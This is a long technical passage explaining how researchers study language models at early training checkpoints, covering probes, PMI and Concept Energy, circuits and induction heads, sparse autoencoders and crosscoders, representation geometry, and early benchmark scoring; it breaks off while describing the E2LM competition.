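| Meaning | Type of named entity; broad category of noun; broad category of verb | Accuracy |

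PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the part of a bigram probability that word frequency doesn't explain:

log p(current word | previous word) = log p(current word) + PMI.

In the invented text about the cabinet, "is" has probability 0.6 after "cabinet" and 0.04 overall, so its PMI is ln(0.6/0.04) = 2.71. A probe can partly predict bigram log-probability from how common a token is, but it can't predict PMI that way. At the last checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the best probes reach an R² of 0.89 for unigram log-probability and 0.82 for bigram log-probability, but only 0.63 for bigram PMI. The gap is wider for trigrams, at 0.76 for log-probability and 0.18 for PMI. The 0.76 mostly reflects simpler statistics, so it is weak evidence that a checkpoint "encodes trigram statistics".

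The level of selectivity can't be compared across properties. For the distance and depth properties, selectivity is negative at every checkpoint, because it is easier to memorise a random label for each word than to work out its place in the sentence. For word statistics, the test uses n-grams that the probe hasn't seen, so the control score is below zero and selectivity is higher than the raw score, sometimes above 1. The control scores change very little over training, though, so selectivity and the raw score usually rise at about the same time.

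### Concept Energy

A probe gives no information about whether training is currently acting on a property. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared the probe's directions with the gradient of the loss, a vector g that describes how the next-token loss would change if the activations moved slightly. They turned each probe's weights into a set of k perpendicular directions U, and computed the fraction of the squared length of the gradients that lies along them:

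π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

The sums run over up to 8,000 positions in Wikipedia text. Among d dimensions, k random directions would capture k/d on average, so they defined Optimization Engagement as

OE = log₂(π / (k/d)),

and Concept Energy as the OE of the real probe minus the OE of the control probe.

The part-of-speech probe has 15 directions out of 1,024, so random directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient. If the real probe's directions capture 4.4% and the control's capture 2.2%, their OE values are log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 and log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58, and Concept Energy is the difference, 1. Because k/d cancels, a Concept Energy of 1 means the loss is twice as sensitive along the real probe's directions as along the control's.

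The actual values are mostly smaller. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the median from step 64 onward was 0.38 for part of speech (a ratio of 1.3), 1.01 for unigram log-probability and 0.08 for depth in the tree. Concept Energy was above zero in 90% of the measurements from step 64 onward in the larger model and 87% in the smaller, compared with 59% and 55% over the first 32 steps. For most of the syntactic and semantic properties it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, overlapping the n-gram regime. This isn't surprising, since knowing that the last word was a noun helps predict the next one even without other context.

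Concept Energy doesn't show that a model relies on a property, as the paper warns. About 45% of the layer-by-property curves also have more than one peak, so there may be no single point in training when the model learned a property such as part of speech.

### The subject–verb agreement probe

In the same study, the researchers also trained a probe to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They used Wikipedia sentences cut off just before the verb, each with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". After removing sentences whose verb was "is" or "are", they had 29,985 left, and they made sure that no beginning appeared in both the training and test sets.

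| Method | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess plural | 0.669 | 33.1% |
| Look up the last word only | 0.847 | 15.3% |
| Probe on the 410-million-parameter Pythia | 0.93 | 7% |

The lookup predicts whichever verb number most often followed that last word in the training sentences. It probably does so well because of how the group chose the sentences. If the last word is a noun that disagrees with the subject in number, a singular noun means the verb is plural. The lookup can therefore learn to predict the opposite of the noun's number, which would be wrong for "The key is".

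The probe makes 79% fewer errors than the majority baseline and (15.3 − 7)/15.3 = 54% fewer than a baseline that uses only the last word. The second figure is the better estimate of what the activations add. The probe reaches 0.93 accuracy only after roughly 1,000 steps. A probe at an earlier checkpoint that scored 0.84 would be well above the majority baseline's 0.669, but it would not be evidence that the activations encode anything more than the last word.

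### Three dates for one skill

For subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues obtained three dates from the same model:

| Measure | Step | Event that sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 297 | Steepest rise in the probe's selectivity |
| Loss geometry | 357 | First clear peak in Concept Energy |
| Behaviour | 1,414 | Steepest rise in accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sets |

Using behaviour instead of a probe can date Pythia's learning of agreement almost five times later. None of the estimated steps is a saved checkpoint. For the two curves that measure a rise, the study finds the interval between neighbouring checkpoints with the steepest rise on a logarithmic axis, then takes its midpoint, √(t₁ × t₂). The figure of 1,414 is √(1,000 × 2,000), so the evidence places the rise somewhere between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Pythia's warmup also ends in that interval. The other two dates are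 weighted averages over layers, and the study treats them as coinciding because they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

Averaging over layers can also give a date at which little changes. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the decodability of unigram log-probability rises fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The combined date falls between these two intervals.

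The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences. The probe's sentences all had a misleading noun before the verb, while most of BLiMP's agreement sets put the verb right after its subject. The gap between the two dates could partly reflect that difference.

He and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the probe and the model the same items, such as "The keys to the cabinet" with a choice between "are" and "is". When dividing the data, they kept all prompts with the same noun in the same part, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising nouns. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's choices were still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone also stayed near chance.

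When a probe finds information that an early checkpoint doesn't use correctly, the cause may be the readout, or unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into token scores. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (−1, 2) after "The key to the cabinet", and the matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is" is (0.1, −0.5). The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is then 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9 for the plural subject and −0.1 − 1.0 = −1.1 for the singular one. The model predicts "is" both times and scores 50%, though a probe could identify the subject's number perfectly from the first entry of the activations.

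He and colleagues tested whether the readout sets the timing by training small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Their probe predicted how common the next token would be. With a faster readout, the model's predictions caught up with the probe sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. The evidence from Pythia itself is mixed. Decoding the 1-billion-parameter model's step-1,000 activations with the final readout raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

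The gap can last much longer for a harder task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the probe on a 32-billion-parameter model found the injected signal 98.3% of the time after 8.4 billion training tokens, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

### Unigram statistics remain decodable

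A probe can't show when the n-gram regime ends. Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram distribution of Wikipedia text. It was lowest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then rose as the predictions moved away from word frequencies. The probe for unigram log-probability did not get worse during this rise, and its best R² was still 0.89 in both models at step 143,000.

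A good predictor still needs to know how common each word is and can combine that with the context. The probe therefore detects word frequency at every later checkpoint, even when the predictions barely follow it. To find out when the predictions stopped mainly following word frequency, researchers need to examine the predictions themselves.

### How the order depends on the definition

The study's main claim is that Concept Energy usually peaks before a property becomes easier to decode. Its first definition uses the earliest clear peak, because the hypothesis concerns the first time that training acts on a property. The group also tried the highest point of the curve, and the step by which half of the total positive Concept Energy had built up. These are the numbers of properties, out of 12, for which the Concept Energy event came earlier than the decodability event, coincided with it or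 came later:

| Date of the Concept Energy event | 410M: earlier / coinciding / later | 1B: earlier / coinciding / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

On the last definition, the order is close to even, but within single layers Concept Energy more often comes later. In the smaller model, it comes later in 139 of 288 cases and earlier in 93. Each definition biases the result. The first peak is early by construction, and the halfway point is late for any property whose Concept Energy stays positive until the end of the run. Comparing the steepest rise of both curves would be more natural, but none of the three does this.

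Checkpoint spacing also limits the result. With the first two definitions, the Concept Energy date for a single layer is always a saved step, while the decodability date falls between two saved steps, so the two dates can never be equal. A layer can therefore count as "earlier" even when its dates differ by the smallest amount the checkpoints allow.

Other choices mattered less. Probes trained on separate halves of the part-of-speech data gave nearly the same dates, and using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the counts only slightly. The study covers two models from one family, so it's too early to treat the order as a general rule.

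### What early probe results support

An early probe result is most informative when it beats a probe at step 0 and a classifier that sees only the words. Both comparisons matter when researchers rank skills by when they appear. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson trained four kinds of probe on OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter early checkpoints and recorded when the average accuracy over layers reached 70%:

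| What the probe distinguishes | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words from neutral ones | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive adjectives from negative ones | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Moral from immoral acts, using mild words | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 0.59 | 6,000 |

The order of the dates exactly matches how easily the answer can be guessed from the words, so the dates alone don't show that models learn morality before grammar.

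A transfer test gives stronger evidence. The pairs in the third dataset, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, use four types of construction. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the other three. At the end of pretraining, the probe scored 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a classifier given only the words. The probe's transfer score rose from about 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000. This supports the claim that information about the context, beyond word identity, becomes readable within the first few thousand steps.

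Probes are less useful for tracking later changes. Probe accuracy for morally loaded words was nearly flat after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise could be added to the activations before the probe failed. This figure fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but it barely changed once corrected for the scale of the activations.

Some properties do take most of training to become readable by a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia for bindings, which are links between items in the prompt. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with each checkpoint tested. Word identity is readable from the start, so it can't easily explain a score that begins near the guessing rate and then climbs steadily.

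### Decodability and causal use

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on its predictions.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing a property from the activations. The researchers train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, and repeat until no linear probe can read the property. They then check whether this harms next-word prediction more than deleting the same amount of random information, since deleting anything may do some damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests methods that should remove the target property more precisely.

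Evidence is mixed on whether models use the information that probes find. In an experiment Belinkov describes, researchers adjusted a language model's activations to make an agreement probe more accurate. The model then did better on sentences that test agreement, which suggests it was using what the probe had found. He also reports that work on removing properties such as parts of speech found that probes do not always identify features the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer even though probes recovered little.

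All of these experiments used trained models, and the removal test is harder to interpret at an early checkpoint. At step 512, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia chooses between "is" and "are" at chance, so deleting information about the subject's number can't make its agreement worse. An unchanged score could mean that the model ignores this information, but the model might still use it to predict other words. Researchers would have to measure the loss on all tokens and repeat the deletion at later checkpoints to find when agreement starts to depend on the information.

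## Circuits, learned features and representation geometry in early checkpoints

Researchers can also study a network's internals without choosing a property to probe for, by searching for the components that produce a behaviour, breaking the activations into separate features, or measuring the overall shape of the activations. They developed all three methods on fully trained models. At early checkpoints, the behaviour under study may barely exist or may come from bigram counts.

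### Finding a circuit by ablation

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. A circuit is the smallest set of these components and the connections ("edges") between them that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network and measuring how the output changes.

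Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits at Pythia's checkpoints. One of their four tasks uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary" rather than "John". They scored the model by how much higher it rated the right name than the wrong one. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They then ran the original prompt, replacing the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is called faithful.

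Testing every edge this way at every checkpoint would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients and ranked the edges. The circuit was the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 80% of the whole model's score, using no more than 5% of the edges.

### Weak behaviours and bigram paths

The 80% threshold is a share of the model's own score, so it becomes unreliable when that score is small. Suppose that, with 70 prompts, the estimated effect of removing a head on the average score has an error of about 0.05. If the model's score is 3.0, the error is under 2% of it. If the score is 0.1, the error is 50% of it, and an unimportant head can easily seem to account for half the behaviour. A head could then enter the circuit at one checkpoint and leave it at the next even though nothing in the model has changed.

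A bigram path causes a different problem. Suppose a checkpoint computes its prediction only from the last token, using the bigram probabilities in the invented text. After "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" 0.1 and "is" 0.6, so its score (the probability of "are" minus that of "is") is −0.5. The corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet", ends in the same word and also scores −0.5. Replacing all the activations with those from the corrupted prompt has no effect on the score, so a circuit with no edges reproduces 100% of it. A real early checkpoint only approximates a bigram model, so its edges would have tiny importance scores instead of zeros, and noise would largely decide their ranking.

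The shorter prompts "The keys" and "The key" do differ in their last token. The search would find a path from that token straight to the output, and this path would pass the faithfulness test and correctly describe how the checkpoint handles these prompts. But it would only be a bigram lookup. If a later checkpoint used attention heads for the same prompts, a researcher might conclude that the model had replaced one agreement mechanism with another, even though the first did not involve finding the subject.

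Tigges and colleagues describe circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, as "generally not meaningful". It is safer to interpret a circuit only where the model clearly beats both chance and an n-gram model on the same prompts. Reporting the raw effect of each ablation next to the percentage also helps, because a total score close to zero can inflate the percentage but not the raw effect.

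### What stayed stable in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that models of different sizes mostly learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and that the relevant heads appeared at about the same time as the skill or just before it. In the task with the two names, the name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000.

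Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, about a tenth of the way through training. Its main successor head (which makes the next item in a sequence a more likely prediction, such as "12" after "11") lost that function near the end of training, just as another head gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

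The overall algorithm for the name task was much more stable. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. To check each step, the group divided the effect of ablating the responsible heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer, and they did not shift dramatically during training.

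However, the group ran these checks only at checkpoints where all the component types were already present. The result therefore supports using a circuit from step 10,000 to learn about step 100,000, but it is not evidence about the n-gram regime. The detailed check also covers only one simple task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends.

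### Induction heads and the in-context learning score

One component of these circuits, the induction head, also appears in research on how models use context in general. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token A is followed by token B in the first copy, then at A in the second copy the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, and the second uses it to find the right place to copy from. Because the rule applies to any A and B, it doesn't depend on n-gram counts from the training text.

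Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with the score

S = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀,

where L₅₀₀ and L₅₀ are the average losses on the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. The score is negative when extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, its size rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window.

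The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning to improve is strongest in small models. Models with one layer can't combine two heads in sequence, so they never developed much in-context learning. They did develop it under a modified architecture that let a single layer do the job. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. In large models, the evidence is mostly correlational and comes from as few as 15 points in training. Some other change, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both induction heads and other ways of using context.

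In these models, no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the window. Pythia's warmup, however, ends inside the window, after about 3 billion tokens, so its checkpoints alone couldn't rule out the schedule as a cause.

The score also depends on the stage the model is in, as these invented losses show:

| Stage | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
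| Unigram statistics | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Bigram statistics | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Copying has appeared | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Better at both positions | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Better mainly at token 50 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

An n-gram model makes no use of distant context, so its score is zero however good its predictions are. The first three rows therefore have the same score, although the model's loss has almost halved. The fourth and fifth rows also share a score but describe very different models. In the last row, the model predicts both tokens better than before, but its score has halved, which could be misread as a loss of in-context learning.

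Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a constant score may conceal new mechanisms, because the loss at token 50 keeps improving during training and they think it is harder to cut a fixed amount from a lower loss. Plotting both losses as well as their difference would show this improvement. The loss on repeated random tokens measures copying more directly.

Averages also hide cases where copying makes predictions worse. The group tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter book, in which "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the window, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" because they now gave more probability to another "Dursley".

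### Sparse autoencoders and untrained networks

A circuit's components can have several functions at once, so many researchers look for features, directions in the activations that each correspond to one recognisable thing. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

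Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly. To score features automatically, they have a language model describe each one and predict where it will activate in new text. The score depends on how often the predictions are right.

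Researchers often treat a high automated interpretability score as a sign that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models at step 0, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they gave trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable identity.

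In many settings, the random and trained networks scored similarly on both the descriptions and the quality of the reconstructions. Only the control scored close to chance. The trained and random networks were easier to tell apart at the smallest sizes than at larger ones.

The likely reason is that random layers preserve word identity, which also lets probes succeed at step 0. A feature that activates only on "cabinet" is easy to describe and predict, and it can exist before any training. To check this, Heap's group used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that activates only on "cabinet" has an entropy of 0, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08 nats. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as features became less tied to particular tokens. In the random networks, entropy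 tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the activations associated with single-token features often form clusters from the first checkpoint, while those associated with concept features come together gradually.

An autoencoder trained at step 128 may therefore yield thousands of well-described features that do not come from those 128 steps of training. Before attributing the features to training, a researcher needs to train the same autoencoder on an untrained network and show that its features differ. Step 0 alone may be too easy a baseline, because the size of the weights changes during training. Heap's group found that networks with random weights matched to the trained ones looked more like the trained model than step 0 did, so it makes sense to compare against both.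 For a checkpoint at step 1,000, the matched network would have random weights with the same mean and variance as the weights at that step.

These results don't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues agree that some clearly come from learned computation. Earlier studies found that trained networks scored much better than random ones, but they used one-layer models or models trained on board games. Heap's group suggests that language is different because particular concepts are already rare in text, so even a random network receives input with structure an autoencoder can find. Researchers need to measure the random-network baseline for each new kind of model and data.

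### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Autoencoders trained separately at two checkpoints produce two separate dictionaries, and matching their entries is difficult. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each token, it computes a single list of feature strengths f from the activations of all the checkpoints together, then reconstructs each checkpoint c with its own set of directions:

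x̂_c = W_c f + b_c.

If a feature does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the sparsity penalty pushes the length of its direction at that checkpoint towards zero. A feature whose direction has length 0.01 at step 512 and 0.9 at step 2,000 therefore probably emerged between those steps, provided the activations at the two checkpoints are on the same scale.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. They found two main groups of features. Features in the first group, many of which activate on specific tokens, exist at step 0, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Features in the second group begin to form around step 1,000, and each peaks at some later point. Ge and colleagues see this as evidence for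 a statistical phase, in which the model learns regularities such as word frequencies, followed by a feature-learning phase, in which most of the interpretable features emerge.

This fits the n-gram results well, since predictions were closest to unigram statistics around steps 128 to 256. The timing of the change is less certain because Pythia has a gap in checkpoints before step 1,000 and its warmup may have affected when the change occurred.

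Features also form in a plausible order of difficulty. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that depend on the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, ten or more times earlier. They measured the behaviour of heads in a circuit, while the other study measured features in one middle layer, so the two timings can both be correct. The evidence that complex features generally form later is weaker. Ge's group had a language model rate 100 features for complexity, and the correlation between the ratings and the time of the features' peak was 0.31, which leaves about 90% of the variance unexplained.

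The length of a feature's direction indicates that the feature is present, but not that the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much removing each feature would reduce a model's preference for the right verb in agreement tests. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ|IE|,

where IE_c is the estimated effect at checkpoint c and the sum runs over the checkpoints compared. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, they compared checkpoints at about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000):

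| Feature activates on | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The trend is from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories, and it continued after accuracy had levelled off.

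The shares can be misleading at early checkpoints. Because each feature's shares add to 1, a feature with a tiny effect everywhere can still get a share of 0.9 at one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues set a minimum effect size to exclude such features. The formula also ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that hurts agreement by 0.3 at step 512 and helps it by 0.3 at the end would look equally important at both.

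Bayazit and colleagues also caution that features from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret. Early models may have few recognisable features, or the method may be less suited to them. The crosscoders reconstructed most early checkpoints well, usually adding less than 0.2 nats to the loss. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase grew to about 0.35 nats, and more dictionary entries never activated. Part of the apparent rise in grammatical features may therefore come from annotators finding late features easier to name.

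### Three geometric phases

Researchers can also measure how many directions the activations use, without trying to name any of them. The group behind *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* did this with the last token's activations on 15,000 web passages. They calculated the share pᵢ of the variance that lies along each of the main directions and combined the shares into an effective rank:

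RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is 1.18. A second measure, αReQ, is higher when the variance falls off faster from the largest direction to the smallest, so it rises as RankMe falls.

In OLMo 2 and Pythia, the loss fell almost steadily while the representation geometry went through three phases. During the learning-rate warmup, activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Effective rank then rose two- to threefold, and finally fell as variance concentrated in the main directions. The larger OLMo 2 model seemed to go through a further expansion and compression late in training.

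The researchers link the second phase to n-grams. They compared the models' probabilities with those of an n-gram model that always uses the longest context found in the training text. In Pythia, agreement between the two peaked late in the second phase. The closest match to unigram statistics came earlier, as expected, since the n-gram model also uses longer contexts. Accuracy on a trivia test rose mostly in the third phase, after agreement with the n-gram model had stopped growing.

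The group reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model trained on the same kind of loss, but only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models, so skewed word frequencies are probably part of the explanation.

The early collapse makes it risky to compare checkpoints by the similarity of their activations. Suppose the same text gives the activations (10, 1) at one checkpoint and (10, −1) at another. Their cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, although the second entry, which might be the only one that depends on the context, has changed sign. If the first entry is the same for every text, subtracting each checkpoint's average activation removes the problem. But RankMe's definition already assumes this subtraction, so a few directions can still dominate the comparison.

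When the collapse ends, variance spreads into new directions, and similarity to earlier checkpoints can fall even if everything in the old directions is still there. A sharp drop in similarity near the end of warmup is therefore weak evidence that the model has reorganised its knowledge. Bayazit and colleagues used cosine similarity to help choose their checkpoints, and one of the shifts they found in Pythia lasts from 128 million to 4 billion tokens, which includes the end of warmup. They also saw accuracy on agreement rise from about 50% to over 90% in that period, so their choice doesn't depend on similarity alone.

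Reporting effective rank next to any similarity score would show when a few directions dominate. Rescaling all directions to equal variance would prevent this, but it gives more weight to directions that contain mostly noise. Comparing runs with different seeds at the same step gives a baseline, since two checkpoints of one run shouldn't count as unusually similar if runs with different seeds are just as close.

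### Structures that later training obscures

Early checkpoints are still worth studying because some structures are easier to find there than in the finished model. An analysis of the final model would miss the name-mover head that stopped working at 30 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues also consider their argument stronger for the period when induction heads form than for the end of training, by which time other mechanisms may have come to account for the same score.

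Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, make a stronger claim. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models and linked features that activated on the same tokens. About 50 features in each model, which they call carriers, lasted through most of training. By step 1,000, 73% of the smaller model's carriers and 59% of the larger model's were already present. The group then removed all the carriers from the finished models at once and measured how much the loss rose, in nats:

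| Features removed | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equally broad features that did not last as long | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The first two groups of features look alike in the final model, so the difference between them is evidence that a feature's history contains information that the last checkpoint lacks. The difference is much clearer in the larger model. In the smaller one, the groups' confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90).

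Carriers appear early partly because of how they are defined. A carrier has to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and a feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be stable in at most three. But the definition does not require a feature to exist by step 1,000, so the high shares at that step are still informative. About a third of the carriers were weakly active at step 0, so the untrained baseline matters here too.

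At step 1,000, the carriers already activated on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still close to random. When Stecher and colleagues gave the final model's features their step-1,000 directions, the loss rose by 0.96 and 0.61 nats, at least as much as when they removed the carriers. An early checkpoint can thus help predict which features will matter, but not how they will affect the output.

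The study used no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, so it can't show whether the carriers formed during the n-gram regime or after it. Most of the damage from removing them came from features that track byte boundaries rather than features with recognisable meanings. A feature can therefore appear early, last until the end of training and strongly affect the loss while mainly helping to predict the next token from the most recent ones.

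## Benchmark scores during early training

Developers also use early checkpoints to choose the data or architecture for an expensive run. They train small models with different options, compare their benchmark scores and continue with the best candidate. At early checkpoints, these scores can stay near chance, reflect how often each answer appears in the benchmark, or move by several points between consecutive checkpoints.

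### Answer letters and answer text

A base model, which has had only pretraining, may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Testers therefore compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. MMLU, a widely used test, has 14,042 four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each prompt contains the question, four options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:", and the tester checks which of the four letters gets the highest probability. To do well, a model has to know the answer and connect it with its letter.

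A variant called MMLU-var uses the text of the answers instead. The prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". The tester appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(a) = Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

The model's choice is the option with the highest total. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so many testers divide each total by the answer's length in tokens or characters, which gives a length-normalised accuracy.

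### When a model ignores the question

Suppose an early checkpoint gives the following log-probabilities to four answers, whatever the question is:

| Answer | Log-probability of each token | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| hydrogen | −10.2 | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| helium | −11.5 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| carbon dioxide | −9.6, −1.0 | −10.6 | −5.3 |

For the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?", the total log-probability is higher for "oxygen", which is wrong. The average per token is higher for "carbon dioxide", which is right, but only because "dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon". For a question about the gas animals need to breathe, scoring by total gives the right answer and scoring by average gives the wrong one.

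Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with these four options, and the right answer is carbon dioxide in 40 of them, oxygen in 30, hydrogen in 20 and helium in 10. The checkpoint scores 30% with totals and 40% with averages, while random guessing would give 25%. Someone who used 25% as the baseline would conclude that the model had learned some chemistry. The curve would also rise from 25% to 30% or 40% as the model learned word frequencies and common pairs. If the right answer were usually the longest, a model that ignores the question could score well below 25% with totals.

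Scoring a model on answer letters removes the effect of answer length but not of token frequency. A model that always prefers "A" gets an accuracy equal to the share of questions whose correct answer is A.

A better baseline is the checkpoint's own score on the same prompts with only the question removed. One can also correct each answer separately by subtracting its log-probability after "Answer:" alone from its log-probability after the full question. In the example, all four differences are zero, so the model's corrected accuracy is at chance. This difference is a form of PMI (see the section on probes) between the question and the answer. It is less reliable for rare answers, because a tiny absolute change in a small probability can produce a large difference.

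### The E2LM competition

Developers test most of their ideas in short runs, so they need benchmarks that work early in training, as the E2LM Competition's *From Noise to Knowledge* explains. The competition, part of NeurIPS 2025, asked entrants to design such benchmarks for scientific knowledge. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*.

The organisers trained a deep model with 32 layers and a wide model with 16 layers at each of three sizes, 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, but entrants received only the checkpoints up to 200 billion. Because 200 billion tokens is about two thirds of a full Pythia run, most of these checkpoints are well past the n-gram regime, and "early" has a much looser meaning here.

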